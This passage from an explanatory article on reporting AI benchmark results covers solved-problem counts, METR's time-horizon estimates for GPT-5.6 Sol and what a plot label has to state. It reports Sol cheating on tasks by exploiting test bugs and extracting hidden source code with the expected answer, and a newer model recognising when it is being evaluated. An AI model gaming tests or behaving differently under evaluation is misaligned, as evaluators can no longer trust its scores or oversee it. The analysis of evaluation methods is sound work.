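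The number of solved problems has since risen to 17 of the 68 as of 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so plotting it as a model's score of 25% would be a mistake. The published solutions will also enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI can compare those models fairly only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

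### When the model cheats

A plot can specify the model, harness and budget and still be ambiguous about what counts as success. In its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

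METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

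The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double about every four months, roughly the pace among recent models, this gap equals a year and a half of progress on the horizontal axis.

Each way of scoring orders outcomes differently. A working exploit counts as a success if outcomes are ranked by whether the test program accepts them, and Sol was very good at achieving that kind of success. The same exploit is a failure when the ranking depends on whether someone did the task as instructed. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to an employer who wants work done, but it doesn't fully measure what the model can achieve, since finding a way around a test also takes ability.

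METR based its overall judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, rather than on the horizon. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers with the same scoring rule might still get different horizons.

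### What a plot has to state

A reader needs to know the model, harness, budget, task set and scoring rule behind each point. A sufficient label for one of Astra's results might be:

*GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort; ARC Prize's Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes; $26,098 spent; ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private games; number of actions compared with a human baseline; 62.7%.*

The model's name should include its version, because a family name soon becomes ambiguous. OpenAI has already followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Its scores may therefore be a poorer guide to its behaviour outside tests.

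The description of the harness should cover what the system can remember, which tools it can use and whether another program searches or checks its work. The budget should include the number of attempts as well as the limit on each, since one attempt at $1,200 and four at $300 are different tests. The task set should have a date if solutions may have become public. The scoring rule should cover how the testers handled cheating, and the point should have its confidence interval. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours would then appear as a bar from 5 to 40 hours, with a note that METR counted every detected exploit as a failure.
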